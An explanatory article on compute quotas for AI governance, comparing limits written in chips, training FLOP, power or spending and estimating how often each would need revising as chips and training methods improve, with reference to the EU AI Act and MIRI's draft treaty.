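# Units for compute quotas: chips, training FLOP, power and spending, and how often each needs revising

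## Compute quotas and the four units they can be written in

A compute quota is a limit on how much computing a state or a firm may own or use for artificial intelligence (AI). To train a modern AI model, a developer runs very large amounts of text or other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and corrects them a little at each step. This takes weeks or months on specialised chips, often tens of thousands of them at once. Drafters can set the limit in chips, arithmetic operations, electrical power or money.

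None of the four units measures how capable the resulting AI is, which is what supporters of a quota care about. Each year engineers build better chips and researchers find training methods that need fewer operations, so a fixed quota permits more capable models each year. How quickly this happens, and therefore how often the quota needs revising, depends on the unit.

A compute quota forbids anything above its limit, while the compute thresholds that some governments have adopted impose duties on developers who exceed them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents, but may still train it. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than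 10^26 operations. Much of the research on thresholds also applies to quotas, because both rely on the link between compute and capability.

### Why limit an input

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computing power is easier to govern than the other two main technical inputs to AI development, data and algorithms. Chips are physical objects, so an authority can count them and keep them from particular users, whereas anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm at almost no cost. Large-scale training also needs thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a conspicuous amount of electricity, and a few companies control the key steps in making the chips.

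A limit on capability itself would be more direct, but nobody can say with confidence what a model will be able to do until a developer has trained it, and by then a dangerous model would already exist. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives this as the main reason for limiting computation, which a developer can estimate before training starts. Scaling laws do not solve this problem, because they relate training computation to a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, and a given loss does not translate into a given real-world ability. The laws also hold only while algorithms and data quality stay the same.

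Computing is only loosely linked to danger, and there is a serious argument that the link is too loose to justify a ban. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe computation as imperfectly correlated with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. They conclude that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter to show regulators where to look more closely, and that it should generally not decide on its own which restrictions apply. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute starts from much the same uncertainty but favors a strict limit, on the ground that a driver in fog who knows of a cliff ahead should brake. The disagreement is mostly about how much harm a mistake would do. If a filter is set too low, companies have to do some extra paperwork and testing. A quota set too low would deprive the public of useful AI, and one set too high could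 be fatal if the institute is right about the danger.

### Operations, speed and H100-equivalents

The standard measure of training effort is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of the kind AI chips perform. A FLOP figure is a total, such as all the operations in one training run, while FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) measures the speed of a chip or cluster. Heim and Koessler illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, one A100 performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week.

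Chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits, typically twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. US export rules adjust for this with a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the bit length of the numbers. A chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long therefore has the same TPP at both lengths.

To compare fleets of different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the chip that dominated AI training in the mid-2020s. Definitions of the unit differ. A draft treaty discussed below fixes the H100 at 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a TPP of 15,840. The research group Epoch AI instead compares chips by their peak 8-bit speed, and its *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The two methods should give similar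 results for most recent chips, but they differ for chips with no 8-bit mode. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) divides by the H100's 8-bit speed whatever format the other chip supports. A chip that matches the H100 on 16-bit numbers but cannot handle 8-bit ones therefore counts as half an H100 by that method and as a whole one under the treaty definition. A quota written in H100-equivalents would have to specify which method applies.

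A FLOP quota has to define which operations count as training. After the main run, called pre-training, developers refine a model in post-training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, since fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total when they wrote. However, post-training techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The AI Act's recitals also count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. It adds that the boundary between training phases has blurred, which makes a pre-training count a weaker guide to capability than it once was.

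### A worked proposal: MIRI's draft agreement

The fullest written example of a quota is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a complete treaty text published in November 2025 by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. The treaty would have the United States and China as its leading parties, though the team acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

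The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must declare the run in advance, obtain approval from inspectors and accept monitoring. Runs below 10^22 FLOP have no oversight. For models that existed before the agreement, many of which took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, the draft bans further training above 10^23 FLOP. Developers must count either the 16-bit equivalent of their operations or the raw number in whatever format they used, whichever is higher, so they cannot lower the total by switching to formats with fewer bits.

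In addition to the FLOP limits, any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Chips count as a group if they are in one building, joined by fast connections or working on a task together.

The 10^24 limit was low even when MIRI proposed it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, had taken about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, and a training run at the limit would have cost around a million dollars. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the frontier partly as a buffer against better algorithms, and the draft restricts research into such algorithms for the same reason. Under the draft, the head of the treaty's technical body can change the thresholds immediately if delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council of leading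 states approves it.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the four international proposals that specify numbers. Their bans start at thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and MIRI's is the strictest. Two of the four also cap speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP/s. The lower cap, from a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, equals the speed of almost exactly 10,000 H100s running on 16-bit numbers.

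### One quota in four units

Ten thousand H100s is a convenient size for seeing how the units relate. Suppose that a state may own that many and no more.

To find out how much training the chips can do, Erben and colleagues multiply four quantities: the number of chips, the peak speed of each, the duration of the run and the utilisation. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real run achieves. It typically falls between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. Pilz and colleagues assume 40%. At 9.9×10^14 FLOP/s per chip, a 100-day run then comes to

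10,000 × 9.9×10^14 FLOP/s × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 3.4×10^25 FLOP.

This is close to how Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model, which used 16,384 H100s and about 3.8×10^25 FLOP in total. That total comes from a different method, which needs no information about chips. It multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, then by roughly six operations, two for computing the model's prediction and four for working out the corrections. A more detailed count for the same model gives 4.06×10^25 FLOP. A developer can calculate FLOP before training begins, which is much of its appeal as a unit.

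The best reference point for power is xAI's Colossus cluster. Pilz and colleagues estimate that in March 2025 it had 200,000 H100-generation chips and needed about 300 MW, including cooling and power conversion. That is 1.5 kW per chip, or 15 MW for 10,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder figure of 10 MW for 10,000 chips, based on the data sheet for Nvidia's servers. A power quota would need to specify where power is measured, because that determines whether cooling and power conversion are included.

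Money is the least well defined of the four units. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $26,000 in 2025, so 10,000 would cost $260 million for the chips alone. Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion in hardware, or $35,000 per chip including networking and other equipment, and at that rate 10,000 chips would cost $350 million. Renting them for the 100-day run would cost about $43 million at $1.80 per chip-hour, a price that Heim and Koessler call rather optimistic. A spending quota therefore has to specify whether it covers purchases or rentals, and whether the allowance is annual or a permanent total. An annual allowance for purchases lets the owner add to the stock of chips every year, even if prices never fall.

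### From quota to capability

A total of 3.4×10^25 FLOP does not buy the same capability in every year. To put different years on one scale, researchers use effective compute: the amount of computation that a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with the methods of some base year. If training methods have become three times as efficient since the base year, a run of 3.4×10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of about 10^26. The whole conversion is then

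effective compute = quota × FLOP/s per unit × running time × utilisation × algorithmic gain.

"FLOP/s per unit" is the speed that one unit of the quota pays for. For a quota in chips it is the speed of a chip, for a quota in power the speed per watt, and for a spending quota the speed per dollar. The algorithmic gain is 1 in the base year and grows from there. A quota in training FLOP is simpler. It already states the total number of operations, so the chips, the running time and the utilisation all drop out:

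effective compute = FLOP quota × algorithmic gain.

Effective compute is useful for analysing quotas, but nobody writes quotas in it. Although it would by construction never drift, it is currently a poor unit for writing them. Heim and Koessler considered it for regulation and advised against it. No performance test is agreed on as the yardstick, and different tests give different answers. The figure also depends on how well the finished model performs, so it can't be known before training, and an outsider might need access to a company's proprietary methods to check it.

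If running time and utilisation stay the same, the yearly drift follows from the formula. The erosion factor is the number of times more effective compute the same quota allows after one year:

erosion factor = yearly hardware gain per unit × yearly algorithmic gain.

For a FLOP quota the hardware gain is 1, and only the algorithmic gain remains.

| Unit | Running example | Speed per unit today | Erosion factor |
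|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 H100s | 9.9×10^14 FLOP/s per chip | gain in speed per chip × algorithmic gain |
| Power | 15 MW | 6.6×10^11 FLOP/s per watt | gain in speed per watt × algorithmic gain |
| Spending | $260 million | 3.8×10^10 FLOP/s per dollar | gain in speed per dollar × algorithmic gain |
| Training FLOP | 3.4×10^25 FLOP | does not apply | algorithmic gain alone |

If, to use round numbers for illustration, hardware improves by a factor of 1.5 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3, a quota in chips, power or money has an annual erosion factor of 4.5, and a FLOP quota has one of 3. After two years, these compound to about 20 and 9. The revision interval is the time a quota takes to drift from its original meaning by an agreed factor. It equals the logarithm of that factor divided by the logarithm of the annual erosion factor. If the parties tolerate a tenfold drift, they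 have to revise a quota in chips, power or money after about a year and a half, and a FLOP quota after about two years and one month.

This measures drift in capability, but a government may care more about risk. Heim and Koessler point out that risk can change even when capability doesn't, because society may get better at defending itself against a given level of AI, or the number of people who want to misuse it may change. They therefore treat algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to come down, and they can imagine circumstances in which it should stay the same or rise. The parties can use an erosion factor to measure how far a quota has moved, but they still have to judge whether to move it back.

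### Why cheaper chips leave a FLOP limit's meaning intact

The AI Act requires the European Commission to update its FLOP threshold in light of developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler suspect that the reference to hardware efficiency reflects a misunderstanding. Better hardware makes each operation cheaper but doesn't change how many operations a given capability takes, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP on new chips is no more capable than one trained by the same methods with 10^25 FLOP on old chips.

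Cheaper hardware increases the number of people who can afford to reach a given FLOP level. If that level is a threshold that triggers reporting duties, more small companies have to file reports and the regulator has more reports to read. Heim and Koessler accept this as a possible reason for raising a threshold, though raising it leaves society with more risk. If the level is a quota, more actors become able to break the rule. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that a fixed amount of computation also fits into ever smaller facilities, which are harder to find. Hardware progress therefore makes a FLOP quota harder to enforce, even though it does not enter the erosion factor.

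### Limits on speed and limits on totals

Unlike FLOP quotas, chip and power quotas limit how fast a developer can compute, so a developer can get round them by running for longer. The 10,000 H100s that perform 3.4×10^25 FLOP in 100 days perform about 1.2×10^26 in a year. If the engineers also raise utilisation from 40% to 60% and switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, the same chips perform roughly 3.7×10^26 in that year, eleven times the 100-day figure.

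Longer runs and higher utilisation can deliver only limited gains. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the largest training runs grew longer by a factor of 1.4 each year between 2019 and 2025. State-of-the-art runs usually take two to four months, and Erben and colleagues report the prevailing view that none is likely ever to exceed a year. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%. The erosion factor therefore leaves out run length and utilisation, because they give a developer some slack at the outset, whereas better chips and algorithms add more every year. Drafters who want a chip or power quota to guarantee some maximum number of operations should still base it on the longest plausible run, since the typical run understates what the chips can do.

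A FLOP limit that applies to each training run separately, as MIRI's does, has the opposite weakness because it caps the size of each run but not how many models a developer trains. In a year, 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could complete about 125 runs of 10^24 FLOP each. A cap on chips limits the combined compute for all runs, including the small experiments researchers use to find better algorithms.

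MIRI's draft combines the two kinds of limit. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working on 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore cross the monitoring threshold fairly easily, but would need a very long time to reach the banned range. These times stay the same as hardware improves only because the draft counts H100-equivalents, which fix the cluster's speed whatever chips it contains. If the limit were simply "16 chips", a later chip ten times as fast as the H100 would cut the two years to 73 days.

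## Chip counts: how much more each new chip can do

A quota of 10,000 chips limits how many chips a state owns but not how fast they are. Suppose the state fills the quota with H100s, which date from 2022, and later replaces each one with a B300, Nvidia's top chip of 2025. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) lists the B300 at 4.5×10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That implies about 2.25×10^15 on 16-bit numbers, or 2.3 times the speed of an H100. The state would still be within its quota, but its 10,000 new chips could do the work of almost 23,000 old ones.

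Chips on sale at the same time also differ greatly in performance. The H20, which Nvidia designed mainly for export under US restrictions, has less than a twentieth of the B300's total processing performance, but each would count as one chip under the quota. In an ordinary market, a buyer weighs speed against price and power, and may prefer several cheap chips to one expensive one. Once a chip quota is full, the limit on chips constrains the owner more than money does, so the owner has a reason to buy the fastest chip at almost any price, and manufacturers have a reason to build bigger ones. Chips have been getting bigger and more expensive even without a quota. Between 2007 and 2025, the rated power of Nvidia's best datacenter chip rose from 171 to 1,100 watts, and its launch price grew by 22.7% a year.

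### How fast the best chip has improved

Del Sozzo's group, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected specifications for 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the kind of chip Nvidia makes.) The group fitted an exponential curve to each specification:

speed = α × e^(βt),

where t is the year. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope β, and the yearly growth rate is e^β − 1. For the best chip of each year, 16-bit speed grew by 68.7% a year, which means it doubled every 1.32 years. For all 102 chips it grew by 62.3% and doubled every 1.43 years. The first figure is the better guide to a chip quota, because an owner with a fixed number of places would buy the best chip available. Both rates are for peak speed.

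The smooth curve hides large steps. Four of Nvidia's leading chips show how uneven they were:

| Chip | Release | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Gain over the chip above | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 19 | | |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 16× | 2.0× |
| H100 | 2022 | 990 | 3.2× | 1.8× |
| B300 | 2025 | about 2,250 | 2.3× | 1.3× |

Over the nine years the gain averaged 1.7× a year, almost exactly the fitted trend, but growth slowed with each step. Anyone applying the 68.7% rate to the H100 in 2022 would have expected chips 4.8 times as fast by 2025, about double what Nvidia delivered.

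Much of the early growth came from a one-time change. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers in one step where older circuits handled them individually. Together with hardware support for 16-bit numbers, which arrived in 2016, they raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. Without that jump, the 18-year growth rate falls from 68.7% to roughly 48% a year. Four chips are too few to establish a lasting slowdown, and the next generation may make up some of the shortfall. Still, the long-run rate looks more like an upper estimate than a forecast.

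Studies of broader samples give much lower rates. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that computing performance doubled about every 2.3 years, or 35% a year, and Del Sozzo and colleagues put Epoch AI's comparable 16-bit estimate at 36%. Del Sozzo's group gives two reasons for the gap. Epoch AI's sample covered 170 devices, including many that few AI developers use. Epoch AI also fitted separate trends for tensor cores and for the older circuits, so neither trend includes the jump between them. Del Sozzo's group combines the two because they share the limited space on the chip.

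For a chip quota, combining them is right for describing past gains, since an owner who replaced old chips with new ones would have received the whole jump. It is less clearly right for the future, unless another change of the same size is coming. The broad-sample rate of 36% is close to the 31% a year between the H100 and the B300, a period with no such change. Epoch AI's more recent overview, *What you need to know about AI chips*, puts growth in machine-learning performance per chip at about 1.6× a year since 2015, a period that includes the arrival of tensor cores. A reasonable planning range for the hardware gain in a chip quota is therefore 1.3× to 1.7× a year.

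These rates come mostly from Nvidia chips, but a quota would cover every manufacturer. AMD was far behind Nvidia in 2017, but by 2025 its MI355X was 12% faster than Nvidia's B300 on 16-bit numbers.

### Numbers with fewer bits

A much higher growth figure, known as Huang's law after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, is that AI computing per chip rose a thousandfold in eight years, or 138% a year. It comes from comparing the P100's 19 trillion operations per second in 2016 with the B200's 20,000 trillion in 2024. The P100 figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, while the B200 figure is for 4-bit arithmetic with sparsity, a feature that doubles the rated speed if at least half the values in the data are zeros in a set pattern. Going from 16 bits to 4 usually raises speed about fourfold. Without that increase and the doubling from sparsity, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year, which still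 includes the one-off contribution of tensor cores.

Del Sozzo and colleagues consider the mixed figure misleading, especially for prediction, because the number of bits cannot keep falling. Epoch AI likewise sees little or no room below the 8-bit and 4-bit formats now in use. Developers still benefit from a shorter format, however, if they can train in it without damaging the model. Moving from 16-bit training on H100s to 4-bit training on B300s would give 14 times the speed per chip. Faster 16-bit hardware accounts for a factor of 2.3 and the shorter format for a factor of six. The format change usually contributes a factor of four, but the B300's 4-bit mode is unusually fast, at about 3.1 times the speed of its 8-bit mode.

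Drafters of a chip quota should therefore treat lower precision as a gain that the owner can make only once. They should account for it in the quota's starting level, along with run length and utilisation. If they included it in the yearly erosion factor, they would be assuming that precision will keep falling.

### What counts as one chip

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and the equipment that prints the circuits limits its size. Nvidia's dies were approaching that limit, and with the Blackwell generation in 2024 the company began to join two of them in one package with a very fast connection. Nvidia sells the package as one GPU, and Del Sozzo's group counts it as one.

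The measured growth depends heavily on whether a quota counts dies or packages. Each of the B300's two dies performs about 1.1×10^15 16-bit operations per second, only 14% more than the H100's single die. Most of the 2.3-fold gain between the two chips came from putting two dies in a package instead of one. A quota that counted dies would have loosened by 14% in those three years, and one that counted packages by 127%.

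Counting packages leaves manufacturers free to put more dies in each, with no natural limit. Cerebras already sells a processor that takes up an entire wafer. Counting dies would require rules about which ones count, because AMD and Intel combine dies for computing with others for memory or communication. Dies are also harder to count, because an inspector can see the packages but needs the manufacturer's documents to know what is inside.

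A fast connection between dies is not a reliable test of what counts as one chip, either. Nvidia's older K80 had two dies that communicated through a fairly slow switch on the circuit board, yet buyers knew it as one GPU. Nvidia also sells "superchips" that combine a general-purpose processor with one or two GPUs. A definition would have to specify how to count each of these products, and manufacturers would design new ones with the definition in mind.

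### How quickly owners replace their chips

Better chips loosen a quota only when the owner installs them. Suppose that the best chip improves by a factor g each year, and that the owner replaces an equal share of the stock each year so that every chip serves for L years. The stock's average speed, as a fraction of the newest chip's speed, is then

(1 − g^(−L)) / (L × ln g).

With g = 1.6, a stock of chips with a four-year service life runs at 45% of the speed it would have if every chip were new, and one with a two-year service life runs at 65%. In both cases, the stock's total speed still grows by a factor of 1.6 each year, because each age group is replaced by a faster one. Slow replacement therefore delays the erosion of a chip quota but doesn't reduce its long-run rate. An owner on a four-year cycle could also more than double their computing under the same quota by replacing every chip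 at once.

Epoch AI measured how long leading chips stay in use at the frontier. For designs since Nvidia's V100, the median time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. For all notable models, the median was closer to two years. Chips remain in wide use for other work after that. A chip quota would probably shorten their useful life, because each old chip would take a place that a much faster one could fill. Without a quota, owners can keep both.

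Today the world's stock of AI chips gets newer mostly because owners add chips, rather than because they replace old ones. Epoch AI estimates that the stock's computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents, tripled in 2025, so at least two thirds of the capacity at the end of that year was new. An owner at the limit of a chip quota cannot add chips without retiring one for each new one it installs.

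The change can still be abrupt when a new chip model arrives. Epoch AI's *AI chips* records that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. The computing capacity of those shipments doubled, to two million H100-equivalents. Capacity grew faster than the chip count because the mix had shifted to more powerful chips, which raised average speed per chip by about a fifth in three months. An authority that reviewed a chip quota annually could find almost no change one year and a large change the next.

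### Counting in H100-equivalents or TPP

The usual fix is to limit the chips' combined rated speed. A quota of 10,000 H100-equivalents allows 10,000 H100s or about 4,400 B300s, so the erosion factor no longer includes the gain in rated speed. This also largely solves the problem of whether to count dies or packages, because two joined dies have the same combined speed whether they count as one chip or two.

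Numerical precision remains a difficulty, even though TPP adjusts for the number of bits. If a chip supports several formats, the US rules use the one with the highest TPP. For the B300 that is the 4-bit mode, which runs at 14,000 trillion operations per second. Multiplying by four bits gives a TPP of 56,000, compared with 15,840 for the H100. One B300 therefore counts as 3.5 H100s by TPP, but as 2.3 by 16-bit or 8-bit speed. A quota equal to 10,000 H100s by TPP would allow about 2,800 B300s, which together would be 36% slower at 8-bit or 16-bit training than the H100s they replaced. Owners who do not train in 4-bit formats would avoid such chips, and manufacturers could offer them versions with a slower 4-bit mode.

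Manufacturers also supply the rated speeds themselves. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to infer some values because Nvidia publishes less detail about its newest chips than it used to. The published peaks assume a boosted clock speed that a chip can hold only briefly before it overheats. Nvidia also sells the same die with different numbers of working circuits. The full design behind the H100 has 18,432 standard 32-bit cores, while the products on sale have 16,896 or 14,592, partly so that Nvidia can sell dies with defects. A quota would need an agreed test, or at least an agreed clock speed, and a rule on whether disabled circuits count.

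A larger limitation is that rated speed covers only arithmetic. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory. The H800, which Nvidia made for China under the first US export rules, matches the H100's speed in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic but has slower connections to other chips. Each of the three counts as one H100-equivalent, though they perform differently in a large cluster. Software can make up part of the difference. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained on a few thousand H800s after redesigning how it divided the work among them.

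For most of the past two decades, ignoring memory would have exaggerated progress. The memory bandwidth of Nvidia's best chips, the rate at which they can move data in and out of memory, grew by 29.6% a year, less than half as fast as their 16-bit speed. A new chip with twice the rated speed therefore often did less than twice the work on tasks that depend on memory. For such tasks, a quota in H100-equivalents could become tighter over time. Recent evidence from inference, the running of finished models, suggests the opposite.

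### A test from inference

When a model receives a request, the chips first process all of the input together, which keeps their arithmetic circuits busy. They then produce the answer one token at a time. For each new token, they must read much of the model from memory again, so memory bandwidth often determines the speed. To avoid repeating earlier work, they keep intermediate results for the whole conversation in the KV cache. Large models also need many chips at once, so the connections between chips matter too.

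AI agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps, strain memory in particular because each step adds to the text the model has to take into account. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis finds that cache behaviour, scheduling and the arrangement of memory determine whether a system copes with this work. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), who built a benchmark from recorded coding sessions for the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that the cache already held the needed data in over 95% of lookups. A buyer can learn little from rated FLOP/s about how well a chip handles such sessions.

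Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index to deal with this. The index adds memory and communication between chips to arithmetic speed. Li combined it with data on chip sales to estimate the capacity of the installed stock. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that, by this measure, capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while rated 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

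By the end of that year, the average H100-equivalent could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agentic work as at the start (4.6 divided by 2.6). The new chips must have improved by more than that, because the average still includes the old ones. If the old chips stayed in service and their performance did not change, each added unit of rated capacity brought 2.25 units of inference capacity (3.6 divided by 1.6). Under a fixed quota of H100-equivalents, an owner who replaced the whole stock with the new mix could then do about 2.25 times as much agentic inference, a larger gain than the yearly gain in rated speed that the quota was supposed to remove. An owner who replaced a quarter of the stock would gain about 31%.

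This does not carry over directly to training. During pre-training, better memory and connections mostly raise utilisation, and raising it from 40% can increase a chip's output by at most a factor of 2.5, because at 100% the arithmetic circuits are always busy. Inference still matters to a quota because it determines how many agents an owner can run. It is also now part of training, since in reinforcement learning a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones.

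The gap between rated speed and useful work still seems to be widening with Nvidia's newest systems. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports Nvidia's measurements of Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs from the generation after Blackwell. On agentic coding with the DeepSeek V4 Pro model, it did up to 30 times as much work per megawatt as the equivalent rack of B300-generation chips. That figure is a best case for one model, and only part of the gain comes from faster arithmetic. Koparkar also credits 4-bit numbers, faster links, a KV cache spread across many chips, and software that assigns input processing and answer generation to separate groups of GPUs.

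Some of these gains need no new hardware. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) describes how the company's optimisation tool, Maxwell, rewrote the software that runs a DeepSeek model on B200s. Peak throughput rose to three times that of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for the same job, and the B200s overtook every comparable published result for the newer GB300. A quota written in index points would account for memory and connections, if the parties could agree on a representative workload, but those B200s would have had the same score before and after the rewrite.

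## Power limits: computation per watt

A power quota limits how much electricity the chips draw but lets the owner choose how many to use and which design. Under a quota of 15 MW, enough for 10,000 H100s, the best chip to buy is the one that does the most work per watt. Work per watt improves more slowly than speed per chip, because new chips also draw more power. The B300 is 2.3 times as fast as the H100 on 16-bit numbers, but it is rated at 1,100 watts compared with the H100's 700, so it does only 1.45 times as much work per watt.

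### What the quota measures

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that GPUs account for about 40% of the electricity an AI data centre draws at its peak. The estimate starts with the rated power of the GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 servers. It multiplies this by 1.53 for the rest of each server, such as its general-purpose processors, by 1.14 for switches and other equipment between the servers, and by 1.4 for cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The combined factor is 2.44, so a site with a total draw of 15 MW has about 6.1 MW for its GPUs.

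An owner can therefore gain computing power by trimming everything else, but only if the quota covers it:

| What the quota counts | Draw at a 15 MW site | Upper limit on the gain from trimming |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs only | 6.1 MW | none |
| Whole servers | 9.4 MW | 1.53× |
| All computing equipment | 10.7 MW | 1.74× |
| Whole facility, with cooling | 15 MW | 2.44× |

Nobody can reach these limits, because GPUs need other processors to feed them data and cooling to remove heat. If the owner improves the cooling enough to lower the facility factor from 1.4 to 1.2, the value that Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes for the largest cloud companies, the computing equipment can draw 12.5 MW and the GPUs 7.2 MW, a one-time gain of 17%. Halving the power used elsewhere for each watt that goes to the GPUs would give a one-time gain of 42%.

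Many large owners have already made part of the gain in computation per watt that comes from giving GPUs a larger share of a data centre's power. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, reports that GPUs can take 50% to 60% of the energy in the largest cloud companies' data centres, so raising that share further would at most double computation per watt. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, points out that the major AI developers started out in efficient buildings, so further savings have to come mostly from better chips, models and scheduling.

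The overhead factors are uncertain enough to matter when drafters set a quota. Pilz and colleagues use a factor of 2.03 for the other computing equipment in an H100 cluster and 1.10 for the facility in 2025. By their method, 10,000 H100s need 15.6 MW, while Epoch AI's factors give 17 MW. Part of the difference is that the facility factor of 1.10 is a yearly average, while Epoch AI's 1.4 applies at peak load. Cooling takes more power on hot days, so a quota on a facility's peak draw would allow more computing in a cool climate than in a hot one.

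Drafters must also choose between rated and metered power. A chip's rating, its thermal design power, is the heat its cooling system must be able to remove. Manufacturers set it themselves, with different safety margins. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a textbook that puts the rating at about two thirds of a chip's maximum draw. An authority could add up ratings from data sheets, but manufacturers would then have a reason to rate their chips lower.

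The effect of a limit on metered power depends on whether it applies to peak or average draw. According to Epoch AI, data centres typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance. An owner held to an average of 15 MW could therefore build a site with a capacity of 19 to 25 MW. The meter must also cover electricity generated on site. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* describes how xAI powered its first Colossus data centre partly with gas turbines. A limit on the grid connection alone would not cover that power.

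### Running more chips at lower speed

An owner can also get more work per watt by running chips below full speed. The power that a chip spends on switching its circuits is roughly proportional to

clock frequency × voltage².

A slower clock needs less voltage, so power falls faster than speed. Suppose the owner lowers the clock by 15% and the voltage by 10%. The chip's power falls to 0.85 × 0.9², or 69% of its former level, and work per watt rises by 23%. The real gain would be smaller, because some current leaks through a chip whatever its clock speed.

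How much of this gain the owner can use depends on what the quota counts. If it counts only the GPUs' metered draw, the owner can install 45% more GPUs and get the full 23%. If it counts the whole facility's draw, the gain shrinks to about 3%, assuming that the other computing equipment draws as much per GPU as before, and the owner would have to buy 22% more GPUs to get it. Counting only the GPUs removes the gain from trimming overhead but increases the gain from running GPUs more slowly. The gain from slower running is also limited, because circuits stop working reliably below a certain voltage.

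Data sheets do not show how these effects combine in a working cluster. *MLPerf Power* (2024) describes a method for benchmarking the energy efficiency of machine-learning systems, from tiny devices to data-centre clusters. An authority could use such a test to set a quota's starting level.

### Power and energy

Megawatts (MW) measure the rate at which a site uses electricity, and megawatt-hours (MWh) measure the total it uses over time. A limit in megawatts caps how fast the owner can compute, while a limit in megawatt-hours caps the total computation over the period it covers, much like a FLOP limit.

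One watt is one joule per second, so a chip's FLOP/s per watt is also its FLOP per joule. A site that draws 15 MW for 100 days uses 36,000 MWh, or 1.3×10^14 joules. At the H100 cluster's 6.6×10^11 FLOP per joule and 40% utilisation, that comes to

1.3×10^14 × 6.6×10^11 × 0.4 ≈ 3.4×10^25 FLOP,

the same as the 100-day run in the running example. Under a power quota the owner could keep going for a year and reach 1.2×10^26 FLOP. An annual energy quota of 36,000 MWh would rule that out, but it would allow a site four times as large to do the original run in 25 days. It would also cover every run and experiment during the year, which a FLOP limit on single runs does not.

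The same change in behaviour can affect power and energy use very differently. Ostrovsky describes a proposal for American data centres to shut down partially when demand on the grid is highest. This could free 76 GW of grid capacity, but it would cut the data centres' annual energy use by only 0.25%, which would make little difference under an energy quota.

An energy quota, unlike a power quota, doesn't allow more computation when a run lasts longer. But both quotas loosen at the same rate as chips perform more operations per joule, so both need revising for new chips equally often.

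### How fast computation per watt has grown

The best evidence on whole facilities comes from Pilz and colleagues, who published a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers in April 2025. They ran automated web searches for each 12-day window from 2019 to early 2025, used a language model to pick out the names of systems, and checked the candidates by hand. They calculated growth rates from the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest by 16-bit speed when they started operating.

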